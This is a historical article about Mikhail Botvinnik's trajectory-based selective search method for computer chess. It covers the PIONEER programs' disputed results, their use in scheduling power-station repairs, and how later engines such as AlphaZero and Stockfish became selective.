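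Botvinnik welcomed the idea that a machine could surpass its maker. When the chemist Nikolai Semyonov told him that people could not create an automaton more intelligent than themselves, he replied that a really clever person's automaton ought to be more intelligent than its creator.

### The method, step by step

A small position shows how the method works. White has a king on h2, a knight on e2 and a pawn on h4. Black has a king on e5 and a pawn on h5. The pawns block each other, and White, to move, has eleven legal moves.

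A chess player's ultimate goal is checkmate, but that usually lies far beyond any tree a computer can build. Botvinnik therefore began by giving the program the goal of winning as much material as possible within the variations it could calculate. In this position, White's only target is the pawn on h5.

The program next finds trajectories, the paths by which a piece can reach a target. The knight has two that take two moves, one through f4 and one through g3. Butenko's program found such paths with a 15 by 15 table giving the number of moves a piece on the central square needs to reach every other square of an empty board. The table is large enough because a piece can never travel more than seven squares in any direction. The program can line up the table's centre with a piece's actual square and read off the number of moves to any square on the board.

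Boris Stilman, who joined the project in 1972, described how to turn these distances into paths. For each square, the program adds its distance from the piece and its distance from the target. If the sum equals the distance between piece and target, the square lies on a shortest path. For the knight, f4 and g3 are the only squares that give 1 + 1 = 2. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Trajectory* explains that for a queen, rook or bishop, the program must also record the squares the piece passes over, since the opponent can block it there.

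The horizon limits how long a trajectory may be. If it allows each piece two moves, the knight's attack counts, but the White king's walk to h5 does not, because it takes three. Botvinnik's use of the word caused confusion because other programmers used it for the depth at which the whole search stops. He once spent three hours with Nikolai Krinitsky, chief mathematician at the state planning agency's computer centre, before realising that Krinitsky was mixing up the horizon with the maximum length of a variation.

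The program then adds the pieces that can help or hinder the attack in time. Black's king already guards f4, so the knight would be lost there. The king does not guard g3, and it needs two moves to protect the pawn on h5 but has only one before the knight captures. The attack trajectory and the trajectories of these other pieces together make up a field of play, which some writers call a zone.

A normal position contains many fields for both sides. Botvinnik combined them into what he called a mathematical model of the position, and the program searched only moves that belonged to it. In this example, only one of the eleven legal moves belongs to the model, knight to g3. The program scores the final positions by counting material and works backwards by minimax. White appears to win a pawn.

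In fact, Black has a defence. After the knight goes to g3, Black's king moves to f4. If the knight takes the pawn, the king goes to g4 and attacks both the knight and the pawn on h4. White can save only the knight, and a king and knight cannot checkmate a lone king, so the game is a draw.

A horizon of three moves solves the problem because it includes the Black king's path to h4 and, with it, the White king's move to h3, which protects the pawn. White can now make this move before capturing on h5 and keep the extra pawn. However, a longer horizon adds trajectories and fields and makes the search larger.

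Botvinnik designed these steps for unfamiliar positions. For familiar ones, he wanted the program to use stored experience, much as a master uses a library. It could look for an exact match in a collection of known endgames or for a similar position whose solution might help. One of his programmers later noticed that Shannon had written about this kind of association in 1950.

### Inexact problems and chains

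Botvinnik saw chess as one of a large class of problems that he called inexact, and his group later applied the same approach to planning power-station repairs. His 1984 book defines a problem as inexact if the solver uses minimax on a truncated search tree, and exact if the computer can apply minimax to the complete tree. A computer with more speed or memory can therefore turn an inexact problem into an exact one.

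A program can search only part of the tree of possible moves. Botvinnik explained that the more moves it considers in each position, the fewer moves ahead it can look. He hoped that looking far ahead at only the sensible moves would give a more accurate answer than looking a short way ahead at all of them.

Botvinnik's model of chess originally had three levels: the attack trajectories, the fields around them and the whole set of fields. To choose which move to examine first, the program judged how practicable each trajectory was by itself. Botvinnik admitted that this did not work well. He knew that fields could overlap, but his group had not known how to analyse this.

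By 1982 the model had four levels. The program now used the fields to form chains of trajectories, and the set of chains became the model of the position. Each chain had its own main attack and target, but as a first approximation its trajectories belonged to two fields. In the small position above, White's attack on h5 and Black's attack on h4 are separate fields, but when Black's king reaches g4 it threatens both the attacking knight and the pawn, so White finds the right order of moves only by considering the two attacks together. Reznitsky and Chudakoff, who were still working on the program in 1990, described a chain as a group of pieces with their trajectories towards a goal.

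Chains also changed the scoring by letting Botvinnik define something he had long wanted, a "situational value" for each piece that depended on what it was doing. The more valuable the chain a piece belonged to, the higher its situational value. This matters most in a sacrifice, when a player gives up material now to gain more later. A simple count of material shows only the loss at first, but the new score could rise during the combination, as it did in a test on Botvinnik's 1938 win against Capablanca.

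### Judging which moves matter

Botvinnik argued that a master first works out what is important in a position and then examines hardly more than one move at each point. With a branching factor of 1.2, those 1.5 million sequences would reach 78 half-moves, as long as many complete games. He also claimed that full-width search had no connection with the essence of a problem and so ruled out a good assessment of the position. That claim is overstated, because Shannon had designed his scoring formula, with its terms for weak pawns and mobility, for exactly that kind of search.

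The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a program can tell which moves matter before examining them. Brudno objects that this is generally impossible, though people are much better at it than computers. Small errors also accumulate. If a selection rule keeps the necessary move 99 per cent of the time, the chance that it does so for 20 half-moves in a row is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent, the chance falls to about 36 per cent.

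Overlooking an opponent's reply is especially dangerous because it can lose the game at once, whereas a program that misses a good move of its own may still find a decent alternative. Even with perfect alpha–beta pruning, a full-width search to a set depth has an effective branching factor of about six, the square root of the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position. To bring that factor close to one, a program has to rely on its rules for leaving moves out.

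Botvinnik's rules were better than simple guesses because the program could establish from the geometry of the board, without searching, that a piece cannot reach an attack in time. The program could also revise its choices as it searched. Stilman's appendix to Botvinnik's 1984 book covers how to form new fields during the search and how to "freeze" trajectories that have lost their connection with an active one.

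But geometry can show only that a piece is irrelevant to a particular attack within a particular horizon. In the example above, Black's decisive counterattack appeared only when the horizon was extended from two moves to three. Some strong moves also attack nothing, such as a waiting move that leaves the opponent with only bad choices.

The early results fit this criticism. One of Botvinnik's co-workers told Brudno that the program would find a weakness and attack it while missing a checkmate in two moves. When the programmers added a special rule to fix this, the program failed to take an undefended piece. This is one person's recollection, but these are the kinds of mistakes to expect from a program that leaves out too much. A reviewer of the 1984 book, quoted in a newsgroup argument involving Vardi, also complained that the book's sample trees left out moves that the program's own rules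 should have included.

The method was also easy to apply with the answer already in mind. Thompson once showed Botvinnik's team a position in which Alekhine had sacrificed his queen to force checkmate, and they worked through it with pencil and paper. A reporter from the chess news site ChessBase had secretly removed a white pawn, which made the sacrifice lose. Botvinnik noticed, but his team still concluded that their program would find the sacrifice.

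Later programmers compromised by searching a little before deciding what to ignore. Sherwin (2021), in *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning, by Michail M. Botvinnik*, turned his understanding of the 1970 book into such a procedure. The program plays a quiet move, lets the opponent pass, plays another quiet move and checks whether the two together create a threat. If they don't, it drops them or searches them less deeply. Another programmer in the same discussion pointed out that modern chess programs are also highly selective, although they still examine enormous trees.

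## What the PIONEER programs achieved

Botvinnik's group worked on its chess program for about twenty years, but no complete game by it is known. The evidence of what it could do consists of a few positions that the group itself chose. The same programmers also wrote a planner for power-station repairs, which, by Botvinnik's account, went into service after a few months' work.

### The team and its computers

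Butenko, the first programmer, left in 1970 to write his own chess program. Stilman and Alexander Yudin joined two years later and got time on a British mainframe, the ICL 4/70. The other main programmers were Michael Tsfasman, Alexander Reznitsky, Vadim Mirniy and Mikhail Chudakoff. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pioneer*, the program got its name in 1977, when the organisers of the second computer world championship invited it to Toronto. It did not play in the championship. In 1978 the universities of Mannheim and Dortmund and the American firm Control Data each gave the group computer time for half a year.

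In June 1982 Botvinnik said the chess program was still unfinished because the problem was hard, the mathematicians had lost heart and, above all, the group had too little computer time, sometimes none. He later gave details in an interview with the journal of the International Computer Chess Association (ICCA), parts of which appear in the newsgroup argument involving Vardi. The group had a computer for sixteen hours a week, on Sundays and at night. A single search tree took six or seven hours, so the programmers could run about two a week.

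The program had grown to about 60,000 lines of Fortran, written by mathematicians who did not play chess. Botvinnik said it had too many errors to play games, but he maintained that, apart from these, it already built its search tree as a master would. Two of his four mathematicians had left by then.

### The Réti study

Before trying whole games, the group tested the program on endgame studies, which are composed positions with a single surprising solution. Botvinnik wrote that the group prepared eleven studies and ran three, and that those three gave all the information needed. The best known is by Richard Réti. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. White moves first and must draw.

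White looks lost. Black's pawn needs four moves to become a queen, and White's king is two moves too late to catch it. Black's king is close enough to stop White's pawn on c6.

The solution is to walk White's king diagonally, to g7, f6 and e5, which brings it closer to both pawns at once. If Black answers by advancing the pawn to h4 and then moving the king to b6, White's king arrives on e5. If Black then captures on c6, White's king goes to f4 and catches Black's pawn. If Black advances the pawn instead, White's king goes to d6 and helps its own pawn through, and both sides get a queen.

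The study suits Botvinnik's method because a king covers four ranks in four moves whether it goes straight or diagonally. A program that lists all the shortest trajectories therefore includes the diagonal ones. PIONEER's tree contained only 28 positions.

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion who wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon University, did not trust that tree. In *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* (1994), he called PIONEER's examples "manicured", by which he meant that someone had adjusted the program until it got a few chosen positions right, while it could do little else. Berliner had done the same around 1969, when he tuned his own program's openings until it could beat a stronger one that always played the same game.

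Berliner called Botvinnik's 1970 book "magnificent" and said its exact descriptions of what strong players see at a glance had considerably influenced several of his own programs. But the book had set 60 problems for a future program to solve, and Berliner found only one of them, the Réti study, among the results published in 1984.

Berliner's main objection to the 28-position tree was its scoring. In one line, Black's king moves to b5, where it can no longer catch White's pawn, and White gets a queen while Black still has a pawn. The tree gives this a value of 8, which matches a plain count of material (9 − 1). In another line, White loses the pawn and Black's can no longer be caught. A plain count would give −1, but the tree gives −200. The program apparently scored an unstoppable pawn as a win, so Berliner asked why it had wasted time on a king move that made White's pawn unstoppable.

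He also found illegal moves. In one line Black's king moves to b7, and the pawn captures it for a score of +200. Many chess programs detect illegal moves by letting the other side capture the king, so this line may be harmless. But in another line the king also moves into check, and the tree stops with a score of 0 without the capture.

These oddities show that the program did not apply its rules consistently. They could come from tuning or from the bugs that Botvinnik admitted. In any case, the study was a weak test by 1984. Berliner wrote that any leading program of the time, searching nine half-moves deep and remembering positions it had already examined, would have solved it in seconds.

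The newsgroup argument contains a hostile review of the 1984 book that makes many of the same points. Like Berliner, the reviewer worked at Carnegie Mellon and used the word "manicuring", so he probably wrote both texts, and they should not count as independent judgements.

### The Capablanca sacrifice

The group's showpiece was Botvinnik's 1938 win against Capablanca. On move 30 Botvinnik gave up a bishop to lure Black's queen away from e7, where it blocked a White pawn on e6. He then gave up a knight, and the pawn's advance decided the game.

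Belle's designer, Ken Thompson, visited Moscow in 1982 with Frederic Friedel, later a co-founder of ChessBase. PIONEER's programmers told them that its method found the bishop sacrifice in a couple of minutes. Friedel (2020) recalled that the explanation sounded convincing, but that the team could not show them the computer or the program. Friedel played his trick with the missing pawn in Alekhine's position the same afternoon.

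The visitors concluded that if the group had a program at all, it was mainly tuning it to find the Capablanca sacrifice. Their doubt that a program existed goes too far, since two German universities had hosted the work and related software was already planning repairs, but their suspicion of tuning is more reasonable. The figure of "a couple of minutes" is hard to reconcile with the six or seven hours per tree that Botvinnik later mentioned, although the program and the machine may have changed by then.

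### Three positions from 1993

The ICCA's journal published Botvinnik's article "Three Positions" in June 1993. By then he was calling the program CC Sapiens. One position came from another of his own wins, against Alexander Kotov in 1955, and another was apparently the Réti study again. The third came from Kasparov's 1989 game against the Hungarian grandmaster Zoltán Ribli.

In the Kasparov game, White (king g1, queen c6, rooks b5 and d2, pawns a2, e2, f2, g3 and h2) faces Black (king g8, queen a4, rook f8, bishop e3, pawns a6, e6, f7, g7 and h7). According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *CC Sapiens*, the program examined 18 positions and chose to move the rook from d2 to d8. This is the winning move. The analysis behind it was faulty:

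1. White's rook goes to d8, and Black's queen captures the rook on b5.
2. White's queen goes to d6, threatening mate, and Black's bishop takes the pawn on f2 with check.
3. White's king takes the bishop, and Black's rook moves to e8.
4. White's queen goes to e7.

The last move loses because White's queen leaves d6, where it was guarding b6. Black's queen can then go to b6, giving check and attacking the rook on d8, and Black wins the rook. White should instead push the a-pawn to a4 to drive Black's queen away.

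Black also had a better third move, a queen check on f5, which the program did not search. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Thought, had gone through the position with Kasparov and knew that White still wins, but only by moving the king up the board for more than 30 half-moves. Hsu wrote that an improved Deep Thought found the whole line in under three minutes. Berliner's own program got this variation wrong at first, and Hsu's correction led Berliner to find a serious bug in it.

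Botvinnik had commented on the 18-position tree, "Truly, the manner of operating of a master at the board!" According to a footnote three pages later, an error in the subroutine that finds forks caused the bad move, and a correction would follow. Berliner (1993), in *ICCA members and other interested in Computer Chess*, called the presentation fraudulent and complained that the association would not print his reply without major revisions. The association later published a revised version. Bronstein also criticised the article in the journal, and the editors wrote that they welcomed the controversy.

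Fraud seems unlikely here. A former world champion inventing a search tree would hardly have included a move that loses a rook to a simple fork. More likely, the program made the mistake and Botvinnik, pleased with the first move, did not check the rest.

Berliner's technical argument is stronger than his accusation. In the Kotov position, the program stopped searching one line while White was a pawn ahead and evaluated the position as lost for White. The evaluation was correct, but Berliner pointed out that White could draw if Black had an extra pawn on h7. Recognising such differences by rules alone would require an enormous number of rules, while searching about twenty more positions would show whether White was lost. He concluded that a plan always needs a search to act as "devil's advocate".

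### Why it never competed

The 1989 computer world championship took place in Edmonton, Canada. Berliner wrote that Botvinnik was offered a machine a hundred times faster than his own, and a paid trip for himself and an assistant two weeks before the event, but he declined.

The offer would have resolved his complaint about machine time. A computer a hundred times faster would finish a six-hour search in under four minutes, close to the normal pace of a tournament game. But the program would still have contained errors, and two weeks was not long to remove them from 60,000 lines of code.

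Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990) gave the most candid assessment. They ran the program on a personal computer with a 20 MHz processor and reported that it was too slow for tournament conditions, with searches taking up to several hours. It also failed to solve some positions, especially endgames. They wrote that in most cases it found the strongest move in a human way, using small, narrow and deep search trees. However, they were judging their own work, and "most cases" means little without a list of positions chosen by someone else. The project ended the same year, when both lost their jobs.

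Parts of the method did reach programs that played. David Kittinger, who wrote the software for the Novag Constellation, a chess computer sold in the 1980s, said that it was the first commercial program to generate moves from tables of the kind Botvinnik had proposed. Kittinger had refined the technique to make it faster. The tables helped programs list moves, but Botvinnik's main aim was a method for deciding which moves a program should ignore.

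### Planning power-station repairs

Around 1980 Botvinnik's institute asked his programmers to help schedule repairs to generating units. Units have to shut down for repairs, and a planner must spread the shutdowns out so that the grid always has enough power in reserve. Technicians had been drawing up these schedules by hand.

PIONEER-2, written in a few months, produced a monthly plan for the power system of central Russia in October 1980. The plan covered 200 units and took 40 seconds to produce. The dispatch centre did not believe the result at first, because it differed from the plan its technicians had already made. Botvinnik wrote that the matter was settled in the program's favour a day or so later, and the centre adopted it.

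PIONEER-3 then planned a year of repairs for 600 units across the Soviet Union. The plan for 1982 took 3 minutes 19 seconds. A more complex version, which also kept down the extra reserve power needed to cover units under repair, took 12 minutes 6 seconds to plan 1983.

If each of 200 units can start its repair on any of 30 days, there are 30²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹⁵, possible monthly plans. For 600 units and 365 days, there are about 10¹⁵³⁷. Botvinnik took the short running times as proof that a master's method turns a search into an analysis, so that the size of the problem hardly matters.

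A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy. There are about 10³⁷⁵ ways to arrange 200 names, but a computer can alphabetize them almost instantly because a simple rule shows which changes are improvements. The repair-planning program may have benefited from a similar rule.

Botvinnik explained that planning repairs to the power grid was easier than playing chess because the repair data reached the computer almost ready for analysis. In chess the important facts are hidden in the position, and extracting them was most of the program's work. A repair plan also has no opponent, so if the planner overlooks a good alternative, the grid merely keeps a little more power in reserve than it needs.

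Everyone who vouched for the planner had worked on it. Reznitskii and Shtilman (also spelled Reznitsky and Stilman) described PIONEER-2 in *The pioner method in computer-aided scheduling of power facility maintenance* (1983), a paper in a Soviet journal of automatic control. Stilman later wrote in *A Linguistic Geometry for 3D Strategic Planning* that such programs scheduled maintenance all over the Soviet Union and that the group had implemented its chess model "in full". Botvinnik's own preface contradicts the second claim.

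It is quite believable that the planner worked and that dispatchers used it. Judging how good it was would require comparing the reserve power needed under its plans, the technicians' plans and those of a standard optimisation method for the same units. No such comparison seems to have been published.

### From repairs to the whole economy

In 1982 Botvinnik expected PIONEER-5, which would handle several resources at once, to be ready by December. It would start with rough local plans, combine them at higher levels, then send corrections back down so that the local plans served the whole system. He wrote that if its trials went well, it should be able to plan "any branch of the economy" as a first approximation.

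His own account of the repair planner gives good reason to doubt this. That problem was manageable because the data arrived nearly ready for use, but factories and ministries would first have to find out what everyone needed and could produce, and many had reasons to misreport it.

Botvinnik kept the idea after the Soviet Union broke up. He worked with the mathematician Vasily Vladimirov and the economists Evgeny Cherevik and Vitaly Vygodsky on EC Sapiens, the economic counterpart of CC Sapiens. There is no sign that any government or company used it for planning.

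Stilman left the group in 1988, moved to the University of Colorado at Denver, and took the work in a different direction with a theory he called Linguistic Geometry. It replaces the chessboard with any set of points and the pieces with any two opposing sets of movable units. For each unit, a relation specifies which points it can reach in one step.

A trajectory then becomes a string of symbols. A knight's path from e2 through g3 to h5 is written a(e2)a(g3)a(h5). Formal grammars, sets of rules like those linguists use to generate sentences, produce the strings and join them into networks that correspond to Botvinnik's fields of play. Stilman applied the theory to an invented battle between spacecraft and reported search trees with a branching factor close to one. The theory improves on PIONEER by defining the ideas exactly and making them independent of chess. But Stilman devised the example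 himself, and its small tree leaves open the old question of how often the method discards a move that matters.

### Last years

In September 1991, when Botvinnik was 80, the University of Ferrara in Italy gave him an honorary degree in mathematics for his work on computer chess. In a 1994 paper, he and his three CC Sapiens colleagues described the program as still incomplete. They had added chains that linked important squares, such as weak points in a pawn structure, alongside the older chains of pieces. They also predicted that programs that understood a problem might well overtake brute force. The project ended when Botvinnik died in May 1995.

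### Selective search after Botvinnik

Deep Blue's brute-force victory over Kasparov came two years later. Since then, however, the strongest programs have become far more selective.

They mostly use a quick search to decide which lines to search more thoroughly. For instance, a program may let the opponent move twice in a row and stop searching that line if its own position is still very good. It also searches unpromising moves less deeply and returns to any that turn out better than expected. Shortcuts like these bring the effective branching factor below two, compared with about six at best for a full-width search. Looking 30 half-moves ahead means examining about 8 million positions at a factor of 1.7, but about 2 × 10²³ at a factor of six.

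AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, came closer to what Botvinnik had in mind. By playing against itself, it trained a neural network to judge which moves were worth examining and which side stood better. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Botvinnik had been right that good judgement could make up for a much smaller search. But AlphaZero did not use his trajectories or fields, and nobody had programmed a master's rules into it.

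Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions in 2020 and later dropped its handwritten scoring formula. Version 17.1, released in March 2025, still combines the network with a search of millions of positions a second. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a network that plays blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching. It learned from ten million games that Stockfish had evaluated, so its evaluations depend on an enormous amount of search done beforehand.
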